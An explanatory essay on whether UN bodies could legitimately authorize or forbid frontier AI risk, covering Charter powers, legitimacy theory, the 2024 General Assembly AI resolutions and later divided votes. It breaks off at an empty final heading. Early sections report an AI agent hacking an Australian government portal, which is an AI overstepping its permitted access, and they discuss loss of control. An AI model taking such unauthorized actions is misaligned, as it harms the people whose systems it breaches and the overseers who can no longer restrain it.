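# Whether United Nations Bodies Could Legitimately Authorize or Forbid Frontier AI Risk

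## What it would mean for the United Nations to authorize or forbid a risk

States founded the United Nations (UN) in 1945 under a treaty, the Charter, and it now has 193 members. All of them have a seat in the General Assembly, and fifteen sit on the Security Council, which deals with threats to peace. Both bodies have taken up artificial intelligence (AI) in the past few years. Whether either could decide, for everyone, how much danger from AI the world should accept depends partly on the powers the Charter gives it. It also depends on whether the body has any right to decide for the people who would bear the danger, which no treaty can settle by itself.

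Frontier AI risk is the chance of catastrophic harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems, meaning those that can perform a wide variety of tasks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The harm could come from misuse or from a loss of control, which *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines as people having no dependable way to steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The panel, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, did not estimate the probability of losing control. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The danger crosses borders because the systems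 work over international networks. In June 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself) belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and got into non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Australians had no vote on the American laws that governed the company. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) also notes that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

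### Five acts

Suppose the owner of a quarry wants to blast rock on the hill above a village. The villagers meet, hear an engineer on the odds of a landslide, and argue. They have *discussed* the risk, but the owner is as free to blast as before. At the next meeting they vote to urge the owner to wait for the dry season, which is a *recommendation*. It may embarrass the owner, but blasting the next day would still break no rule.

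Suppose the village council now has real power over explosives. If it grants the owner a license, it *permits* blasting that would otherwise be wrong. It *forbids* blasting by banning it, and the owner then has a duty to stop even if the council has nobody to enforce the ban. *Enforcement* is a separate act, such as sending a constable to lock away the dynamite.

People tend to confuse these acts, especially when a body stays silent. If the first meeting ends without a vote and the owner then blasts, the village has tolerated the blasting but has not authorized it. The same distinction applies at the UN. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare hack in a UN speech in September 2026. That was discussion before a very wide audience, but it changed nobody's duties.

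In law, an authorization works by lifting a prohibition. Article 53 of the Charter, for example, bars regional organizations from taking enforcement action unless the Security Council authorizes it. Nothing in the Charter bars a state from letting a company build a powerful AI system, so a UN permit to build one would, at present, permit what is already lawful. A UN body or a treaty would have to forbid the activity, as licensing laws do, before an authorization could have any legal effect.

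Permission may still matter morally where no law forbids the risk, provided that it comes from the people in danger or from someone entitled to speak for them. If every villager agrees to the blasting, the owner does not wrong them by going ahead, whatever the law on explosives. Nobody has asked several billion people about frontier AI, so a UN body's permission would matter in this way only if the body were entitled to speak for them.

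International lawyers draw similar distinctions. In *The Legal Effects of Resolutions of the UN Security Council and General Assembly*, Divac Öberg uses the case law of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to distinguish between resolutions that bind, those that authorize, and those that give or take away powers.

### The powers in the Charter

Under Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, nothing in the Charter authorizes the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". A government that hosts AI companies could argue that this covers them, since their offices, engineers and many of their data centers are on its soil and under its laws. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected when the UN panel treated another break-in by OpenAI's agents mainly as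 a failure of model alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend). They saw a failure of corporate oversight and complained that the panel had sidelined corporate liability. Because liability law is mostly national, their complaint lends some support to the jurisdiction argument, though they were writing about a different subject.

The argument that this is a domestic matter is much weaker, though, when the damage occurs in another country. The Charter doesn't define "intervene" or "essentially", so the point can be argued either way. Article 2(7) also makes an exception, which may matter more than the rule, for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace.

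Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to states, the Security Council or both. Article 11 extends this to peace and security, including the principles of disarmament, but the Assembly must refer any question "on which action is necessary" to the Council. Under Article 12, it may not make a recommendation on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling unless the Council asks for one. Article 13 makes it responsible for starting studies and encouraging the development of international law, which covers both commissioning experts and getting states to draft a treaty. Article 14 is broad enough to cover AI, since it allows the Assembly to recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, whatever its origin, that it thinks likely to impair the general welfare.

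None of these articles gives the Assembly the power to tell a state how to behave. Article 18 gives each member one vote, whether it has a billion inhabitants or about ten thousand, which follows from the sovereign equality of states in Article 2(1). "Important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds of the members present and voting, and most others need a simple majority. A larger majority may give a recommendation more political weight, but it does not make it binding. The Assembly can bind its members about money, since Article 17 requires them to bear the UN's expenses in the shares that it sets. It can use that power to pay for a panel or an office, but not to regulate a company.

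Binding decisions have to come from the Security Council. In Article 24 of the Charter, the members give it primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it "acts on their behalf". In Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. These articles are the closest the Charter comes to letting a few states decide for all.

The voting rule in Article 27 of the UN Charter limits the Security Council's power. Any decision that isn't procedural needs nine of the fifteen votes, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, but its negative vote, the veto, does. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council acts under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. No such rule applies under Chapter VII, so a permanent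 member can veto measures aimed at itself, which is a difficulty because the leading AI companies are American and Chinese.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). Divac Öberg called such findings causative, because they bring a duty or a permission into existence without being one themselves. The Council can then make recommendations or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It says these "may include" cutting economic relations and communications, wholly or in part, and severing diplomatic ties, so the Council can also choose measures that are not listed. Article 42 covers armed force. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other international agreement, so if the Council embargoed advanced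 computer chips, a state could not use a trade agreement to justify continuing to sell them.

Not everything the Council adopts is a binding decision, and Olvera Amado (2024) pointed out in *Binding or Not?* that it is often unclear what is. The usual test comes from the International Court's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, in which the judges looked at the wording of a resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter articles the Council invoked and any other helpful circumstances. Olvera Amado noted that the test remains controversial, partly because its criteria are unclear. As a rough guide, a paragraph in which the Council "decides" something is much more likely to create a legal duty than one in which it "urges" something.

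| Text | Which act it performs | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Report by a UN expert panel | Discussion | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolution urging states to act | Recommendation | Nobody |
| General Assembly decision on the UN budget | Imposes a duty to pay | All members |
| Security Council resolution that only urges | Recommendation | Nobody |
| Security Council decision under Article 25 | Can forbid, permit or order enforcement | All members, or those the Council names |
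| Treaty that states negotiate at the UN | Depends on its terms | States that join it |

The Security Council's binding decisions impose duties on states, so a decision about AI would ordinarily reach a company only through the laws of the country where it operates. The General Assembly cannot increase its own powers by vote alone, because Article 108 requires a Charter amendment to win two thirds of the Assembly and then be ratified by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council.

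### Legal power and the right to rule

Suppose a village council is legally established, but all its members are cousins of the quarry owner. It has *legal competence*, the powers that its founding document gives it, but it may lack *legitimacy*, a moral right to make rules for the village. If the villagers accept its rulings anyway, out of habit or ignorance, it also has *believed legitimacy*.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane base their account of international institutions on the difference between having the right to rule and being widely thought to have it. They point out that people who disagree over whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate are disagreeing about whether it really has that right, not about how many people think it does. Belief still matters in practice,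 because an institution with little force of its own depends on cooperation.

Buchanan and Keohane meant that a right to rule requires two things. The institution's officials must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. The people under those rules must also have moral reasons to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them, whether or not they like each rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a silly one. Buchanan and Keohane also treated legitimacy as a much less demanding standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if everyone supported only the institutions that met their own idea of it, hardly any institution would get enough support to work.

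An obvious source of this right is the consent of states. On what Buchanan and Keohane called the "Pedigree View", an institution is legitimate if, and only if, states created it by consent and under the recognized procedures of international law. The UN does very well by this standard. Every member accepted the Charter, including Articles 24 and 25, so a Council decision on AI that stayed within the Charter would need no further justification.

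Buchanan and Keohane objected that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. Such a government has no right to speak for its people, so it has no legitimacy to pass on to an institution. A defender of state consent can reply that requiring every state's consent protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane thought this protection did not justify letting tyrannies veto the legitimacy of valuable institutions. They added that weak states generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than from their dominance within them.

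Buchanan and Keohane found it much more plausible to count only the consent of democracies, but they did not think such consent was enough to make an institution legitimate. A small democracy can hardly be said to join the WTO freely when staying out would cost it so much. The chain of delegation from a voter to an international official is so long that voters have little influence over what the official does. Most important for a danger that crosses borders, a democratic government answers to its own public and may neglect everyone else, including the people of undemocratic states, who then have nobody accountable to them. Buchanan and Keohane also did not think every democracy strictly had to agree, because the objection of a democracy waging an unjust war hardly discredits an institution set up to restrain such wars. They settled on a strong presumption that an institution lacks legitimacy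 without the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights.

On a strict democratic-consent view, China's agreement to a global limit on AI would add nothing to the limit's legitimacy, because China is not a democracy. But China is home to several leading AI developers, so it is hard to see such a limit working without its agreement.

Buchanan and Keohane judged that the world lacks the conditions for a global democracy in which every person has an equal say. There is no global public that regularly debates common questions, and no structure through which such a public could control institutions.

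### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Their own proposal, the "Complex Standard", keeps the presumption about democratic consent and adds two sets of conditions. One set concerns conduct. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. It must deliver benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a clearly better alternative is feasible. It must also have integrity, meaning that its behavior roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.

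Buchanan and Keohane's example of failed integrity came from the UN. Under the Oil-for-Food program of the 1990s, Iraq could sell oil under strict controls to pay for food despite sanctions. It sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Buchanan and Keohane thought the most damning charge was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office had followed the UN's own accountability procedures. They also argued that the Council is less legitimate if the way it makes decisions leaves it incapable of stopping large-scale human rights violations, even though it acknowledges stopping them as one of its chief goals. A Council that adopted AI safety as a goal and then could not act because of vetoes would be open to the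 same objection.

The remaining conditions concern information. Accountability, in their analysis, requires a standard of conduct, information about whether officials meet it, and someone who can penalize them if they do not. It matters a great deal who holds that power. The World Bank, they observed, was highly accountable to its biggest donors. So a legitimate institution must also explain its more consequential policies in public and let outsiders challenge even the terms of its accountability. If it refuses, people may infer that it has something to hide, as a buyer would if the seller of a used car refused to let a mechanic inspect it.

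An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the conduct conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. It might fail one or two and remain legitimate if there were no workable alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and there were reason to think it was able and willing to improve. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise allowed international institutions some legitimacy for the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement.

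Someone who wanted the UN to take emergency powers over AI could rely heavily on that allowance. Doing so too quickly risks what Buchanan and Keohane called "duty dumping," which is assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The UN's nearly universal membership does not show that regulating AI is its job.

The standard also fits forbidding a risk better than permitting one. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that make rules and penalize breaking them, and a ban on some kinds of AI development would be such a rule. Permitting a risk of catastrophe fits less well, because many of the people who might die would gain little from the risk and never agreed to it. Exposing people to a risk does not always violate their right to physical security. If it did, no one could legitimately license an airport. But a body that knowingly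 accepted a serious chance of mass death on other people's behalf would come much closer to violating that right than a body that was merely too cautious. Caution can also harm people, for example by delaying a medicine, but it still seems reasonable to ask for a stronger claim to legitimacy from a body that permits such a risk than from one that forbids it.

### Four questions for every case

The Charter and the dispute over consent suggest four questions to ask about any UN body that has dealt with a dangerous activity, whether or not the activity involved AI. A body can do well on one question and very badly on another.

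1. **Does the body have the legal power?** The answer lies in its founding treaty and in the wording of what it adopted.

2. **Who is represented?** Governments cast the votes at the UN, and not all of them speak for their people in any sense that Buchanan and Keohane would recognize. It also matters whether those who bear the danger had a voice, or mainly those who profit from it, and who could block the result.

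3. **Is it accountable, and open about its reasons?** This is particularly hard with AI because of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A body that must decide before the evidence is in should at least publish its reasoning and be able to change its mind.

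4. **Can it make its decision hold?** A ban that nobody enforces still creates a duty, and some states will honor it. But if the few states and companies able to build the most dangerous systems can ignore the ban at no cost, the rest of the world gets little of the protection that was the reason for having it.

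## The General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, from a draft by the United States, and another on 1 July, from a draft by China. It adopted both without a vote. Both are mainly about economic development, and the little they contain on danger is hard to find.

### The American text

The March resolution, 78/265, is the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Fifty-five states sponsored the draft at first, and 68 more, including China and India, had joined them by the day of adoption. The 123 sponsors made up nearly two-thirds of the UN's 193 members and included every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

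The preamble restricts the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain". It presents AI mainly as a way to reach the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 on poverty, health and similar matters. It also lists risks, including discrimination, damage to privacy, false information and wider gaps between rich and poor countries. The list ends with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", which is the closest it comes to mentioning catastrophe.

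In the first two of the thirteen numbered paragraphs that follow, the Assembly "resolves" to close the digital divides between and within countries and to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. This announces an aim, even though "resolves" sounds like the strongest verb in the text. No particular state would be at fault if the divides stayed open. The Assembly then "encourages" states, and "invites" companies, researchers and others, to develop ways of regulating AI. It "calls upon" states to help developing countries with money, infrastructure and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Before the adoption, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that her government took those words to mean "a voluntary basis" (UN General Assembly, *63rd plenary meeting*, official record, 2024).

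Most of the safety content is in paragraph 6, whose seventeen items include testing systems for risks before deployment, letting users and outsiders report incidents, monitoring risk, protecting systems physically, and labeling AI-generated content. AI safety engineers would recognize many of these measures. But the Assembly only "encourages" them, "where appropriate", and in line with each state's "national priorities and circumstances", so a government that tested nothing could say it had other priorities.

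The UN General Assembly asks even less of companies. In paragraph 9 of the March resolution, it "encourages" the private sector to obey applicable laws, which companies already had to do, and to act in line with the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The remaining paragraphs cover sharing good practice on data, continuing the discussion and coordinating UN agencies, and refer to later UN negotiations.

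### The Chinese text

Resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is narrower. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the equipment, skills and institutions they need to make and use AI. More than 140 states sponsored the draft, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary.

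In the second resolution, the Assembly uses much the same verbs as in March and does not ask any state or company to refrain from anything. It encourages states to write AI into national development plans and to invest in it, and it encourages richer states to share technology and train people. It also encourages states to consider both benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI, meaning systems whose workings the developer publishes for others to use and modify.

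In the preamble of the July resolution, the UN General Assembly emphasizes that states "should enjoy equal opportunities in the design, development, deployment, decommissioning and use" of AI. This is the sentence most relevant to whether the world has agreed to build AI. It states a principle but contains no request, because a preamble only gives the reasons for a resolution.

| Verb | Resolution 78/265 (March) | Resolution 78/311 (July) |
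|---|---|---|
| Resolves | To close digital divides and promote safe AI | To close digital divides and increase cooperation |
| Calls upon | States to assist developing countries; states and others to stop using certain systems | States to widen access to infrastructure and skills; the "international community" to keep business conditions fair |
| Urges | States to share good practice on data | Not used |
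| Encourages | States to regulate, test and monitor AI; companies to obey the law | States to plan for AI, invest in it and share technology |
| Requests | Not used | The Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties |

The last row contains the only instruction in either resolution that anyone had to carry out. It applied to the UN Secretary-General, who was to do the work "within existing resources".

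### The call to stop using some systems

Paragraph 5 of the American text is the closest either resolution comes to a prohibition. In it, the General Assembly calls upon all states and, where relevant, others to "refrain from or cease the use" of two kinds of AI system: those that are "impossible" to run without breaking international human rights law, and those that create "undue risks" for people's human rights, especially the rights of vulnerable people.

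On the most natural reading, the Assembly's request covers using a dangerous system but not building one, so a company could train a system that nobody could safely run and not go against the request until somebody used it. Grammatically, "refrain from" and "cease" share a single object, "the use". The drafters used wider wording in the preamble, which lists eleven stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", with development, testing, deployment and use as separate entries. The preamble also warns about improper "design, development, deployment and use", but only the last of these words appears in the request.

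The start of the same paragraph could support a wider reading. There the Assembly emphasizes that human rights must be respected "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems, which includes development. But respecting people's rights while developing a system, for example by not training it on their stolen medical records, is different from not developing it.

A more promising argument is that developers use their systems long before they sell them. A company that has an unreleased agent work on its own software is using that agent in any ordinary sense of the word, so the paragraph may cover some activity inside a laboratory. However, the preamble lists "evaluation" and "testing" separately, which counts against reading "use" very broadly. Training seems to fall outside the request on any reading, which is a serious gap if a system could do damage during training or be stolen as soon as training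 ended.

The standards are loose too. Hardly any general-purpose system is "impossible" to operate lawfully, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon can also do harmless work such as translating recipes. Frontier AI risk would therefore have to come under "undue risks". It plausibly does, because a serious chance of killing millions of people is an undue risk to the right to life if anything is. But the Assembly did not define "undue" or say who should judge it, so in practice the government of the country where the developer works, or the developer itself, would decide.

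Paragraph 5 is a recommendation, so it forbids nothing. The part about human rights law largely repeats what states already owe under treaties they have joined. The part about undue risks goes beyond those obligations and is only a request. States have sometimes complied when the Assembly recommended a ban, as they did with driftnet fishing, so the request could have mattered if the Assembly had specified more precisely what states should stop.

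### What the drafters left out

Both resolutions explicitly exclude military AI. According to ABC News, Fu told reporters in July that the military side was also very important and that China would broadly support a separate Assembly resolution on it. The United States was meanwhile collecting support for its own non-binding declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had backed by the time an American law journal published the note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024).

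Catastrophic risk is missing for a less obvious reason. Neither text contains the words "catastrophic", "extinction" or "loss of control". The March resolution has an item on "human oversight", but its examples are about people reviewing automated decisions, such as a refused loan, rather than keeping control of a system that acts on its own. American officials were aware of the risk. According to the law journal note, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" in her statement welcoming the resolution. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", though her examples were faked political content, biased algorithms and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk may have been left out simply because a resolution built around development goals was the one that 123 states would sponsor.

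There are also no thresholds of capability or computing power above which a developer must do something different, no inspectors and no penalties. The law journal note observed that the March resolution "does not create rules", does not start work on a treaty and does not propose any form of international governance. Some governments were already going further on their own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the developers of powerful AI systems to give the American government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 without breaching resolution 78/265, which had not obliged the United States to keep such a rule.

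### How the Assembly adopts a text without a vote

Adopting the resolution took a few seconds. After an official read out the names of the new sponsors, the Assembly's president, Dennis Francis, asked, "May I take it that the Assembly decides to adopt" the draft? Nobody objected, and the resolution was adopted, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's 63rd plenary meeting. Francis asked nearly the same question when the Assembly declared 2025 the International Year of Peace and Trust and when it extended the contract of the UN's head of security. In July, the Assembly adopted China's resolution on the same day as resolutions on World Kiswahili Language Day and World Conjoined Twins Day, all without a vote, according to the UN's summary, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide* (United Nations, 2024).

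*What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* explains that a text can pass without a vote even if some states are indifferent to it or dislike it. It describes a negotiation in which Mexico and other Latin American states wanted to go ahead and Russia called this "a manipulation of consensus". The chairman believed that one state could block the result and that Russia was doing so. A state that stays silent in such a negotiation gives up the power to stop the text, whereas a state that objects in the General Assembly can only force a vote. The American draft had 123 sponsors, so an objector would almost certainly have lost. Silence in the Assembly is therefore weaker evidence of agreement, though it suggests that no government minded enough to object publicly.

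Adoption by consensus can hide a state's reservations, as it did with Mexico's. Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position after the American text had passed, but Francis had already moved on to another item. He refused her the floor, on advice that she had asked too late, though she replied that she had asked in time. The next day her ambassador sent the speech in writing (Vasconcelos, 2024, *Carta de fecha 22 de marzo de 2024 dirigida al Secretario General*). He wrote that Mexico had joined the consensus but regretted that the text lacked stronger language on human rights and a more explicit reference to international law. Mexico also wanted the UN's coming agreement on digital technology to go beyond principles to concrete commitments.

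### Did the world agree to develop AI?

Thomas-Greenfield said after the March adoption that all 193 members "have spoken in one voice". Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the July adoption a "historic consensus" with "over 140 countries saying yes" in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). A reader could easily conclude from such statements that humanity has considered AI and decided to go ahead.

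This view has some merit. The United States consulted more than 120 countries over several months, and China held four rounds of consultations. The two rivals agree on little, but each sponsored or supported the other's resolution. The Assembly resolved to promote AI and endorsed equal opportunities to develop it. Any government that thought nobody should build advanced AI could have asked for a vote on either resolution, and none did.

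But the states agreed to promote AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the UN General Assembly described such systems as reliable and respectful of human rights. A developer can't cite that agreement as permission to build a dangerous system, just as a quarry owner can't cite the Villagers' resolution to promote safe blasting as permission for a blast with a one-in-ten chance of burying them. The principle of equal opportunities doesn't give a developer permission either. It concerns how states share the chance to build AI, and a rule that forbids every state from building a particular system treats them all equally.

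The opposite view is that agreement came easily because the resolutions were not binding. The best evidence for this is a dispute over investment. In July the Assembly, with American support, called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days earlier the US Treasury had proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. Fu attacked the proposal on the day of the adoption and said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News. The Treasury issued its final rule that October. The two governments had agreed on the wording while disagreeing about whether the United States was already acting against it, which would have been much harder with a binding text.

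The wording still seems to have mattered to states. Mexico regretted its weakness, and the United States put its own reading of "mutually agreed terms" on the record. In Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*, a group of civil society organizations welcomed the March resolution, partly because people far from the UN benefit when states make clear how international law applies to a new technology. The texts probably passed so smoothly because they lacked legal force, but that leaves open how sincerely states meant them.

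The silent adoptions would amount to an authorization of frontier AI risk only if several further conditions held. The texts would have to describe the risk, because people cannot accept a danger through a document that omits it. They would also have to permit something, in words such as "may" or "authorizes", and that permission would have to lift a prohibition or answer a moral objection. States would have to have known that others would treat their silence as consent to the danger, and a state that refused would need a way to keep its own people from being exposed to it. None of these conditions held in 2024. Even if they had, the consent would have come from governments, some of which cannot speak for their people.

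## The divided Assembly vote of November 2026 and what one vote per state represents

On 24 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The committee deals with economic questions, and all 193 UN members sit on it. The draft becomes a resolution only if the full Assembly, known as the plenary, adopts it. РАПСИ, a Russian legal news agency, reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) that the plenary was due to consider the draft in December. Such timetables can slip. In the previous session, the plenary postponed many of another committee's drafts because of a procedural fight over one amendment, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

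Russian reports, including Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), put the number of abstentions at 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release, gave the same 79 and 57 votes but 47 abstentions. It also gave 47 abstentions for a trade vote at the same meeting, so the figure may be a mistake. EconoTimes dated the vote to 25 November, but Russian outlets reported the result while it was still 24 November in New York.

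### A mild text and a close vote

The draft is mainly about access to AI and excludes military uses. It opposes letting AI become the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies, according to *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The draft's 13 paragraphs also cover technology transfer, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", roughly a state's control over its own data and networks. The draft also backs the UN's scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue among governments, both of which the Assembly created in 2025. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

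None of these provisions would limit how dangerous a system a company may build. Wider access could add to frontier AI risk, since more people could build or misuse a powerful system. But it could also make it harder for one government or company to use AI to dominate everyone else, which is a separate danger.

The opponents objected mostly to how Russia had handled the draft. The United States did object to its substance, saying that it favored particular technologies. But EconoTimes reported that Ireland, speaking for the European Union (EU), called the draft an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun, and that Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, thought these were pretexts. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip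 on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he said that Western countries wanted to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and on development aid.

Both accounts have some merit. The EU had welcomed the same panel and dialogue when the Assembly set them up without a vote in August 2025, so it was hardly voting against the institutions themselves. But the earlier agreement also hid a disagreement about development. That August, Iraq's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, warned that the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Those priorities included help with building capacity and a meaningful part in decisions about AI, and Russia built its draft around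 similar demands. РАПСИ reported that Russia had cut the most contentious passages during the negotiations, after other states accused it of quoting selectively from the dialogue's summary and focusing too much on open-source AI.

Some states neither fully supported nor fully opposed the Russian draft. Mexico voted for it but asked other states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue. The American position was more consistent. The United States and Paraguay both opposed the draft, and they had earlier cast the only two votes against appointing the panel's members, which 117 states supported, according to the United Nations.

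The 79 supporters made up 58% of the states that voted yes or no, but only 41% of the UN's members. The 58% is enough when a simple majority of those voting decides. If the Assembly had treated the draft as an "important question", which requires two thirds of those voting, the draft would have needed 91 of the same 136 votes and would have failed.

### The votes on military AI

States have agreed far more readily on military AI. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons since 2023 and on military AI more broadly since 2024.

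| Text | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI | Plenary, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | Plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in nuclear command | Plenary, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Russian draft on AI governance | Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 |

The first of these texts became resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI, encouraged states to keep studying dangers such as an arms race or accidental escalation, and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The resolution explicitly excluded civilian AI, as the resolutions of March and July 2024 had excluded military AI. A company that sells one model to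 both armies and schools therefore falls partly under each set of recommendations.

Only Russia and North Korea voted against that text in committee, and the United States voted for it. A year later the United States switched sides, joined by Israel and Burundi. The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly had decided in that text only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The American government evidently thought that non-binding talks could still lead to binding rules.

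The resolution on nuclear command went further, and the vote was more divided. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, though the resolution is still only a recommendation. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of them have nuclear weapons (though Israel has never confirmed it), and only three other states do. At least 115 of the 118 supporters therefore have no nuclear weapons and were asking other governments to change their behavior, and most of those governments voted against the resolution.

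Russia led the majority in November 2026, but two years earlier it voted against a widely supported draft on autonomous weapons. It said the draft "pursues an unacceptable goal for us" (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024).

### How many people a majority represents

India, with nearly 1.5 billion people, and Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000, each have one vote in the Assembly. A Tuvaluan's share of a vote is therefore about 150,000 times an Indian's.

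Two thirds of the UN's 193 members, rounded up, is 129. The 129 least populous members, from Tuvalu up to Chile with about 20 million people, have about 720 million people in total. That is just under 9% of the world population of 8.23 billion. These figures are based on the mid-2025 projections in the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*.

The seven states at the other end of the list are India (1.46 billion people), China (1.42), the United States (0.35), Indonesia (0.29), Pakistan (0.26), Nigeria (0.24) and Brazil (0.21). Together they have about 4.22 billion people, or 51% of humanity.

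| Members | Votes | Share of votes | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven largest | 7 | 4% | 4.22 billion | 51% |
| Next 57 | 57 | 30% | 3.25 billion | 39% |
| Smallest 129 | 129 | 67% | 0.72 billion | 9% |

The remaining 50 million or so people live in places that the UN's tables list separately from its members, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Palestinian territories.

So states with a tenth of the world's people could pass any resolution, even if all the others objected. A simple majority could represent even fewer people, since the smallest 97 members have only about 280 million, or 3%. These are extreme cases, because small states don't vote as a bloc against large ones. But the number of votes alone is a poor measure of how many people those states represent. A group of 79 members could contain anywhere from 2% of humanity, if they were the smallest, to 94%,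 if they were the largest.

If all 27 EU members voted against the Russian draft, as Ireland's speech suggests, then they, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay cast 36 of the 57 votes against it. These 36 states have about 1.08 billion people, or 13% of humanity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States, so a majority that outvoted these states would still need US cooperation to change what those companies do.

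### Whom the count leaves out

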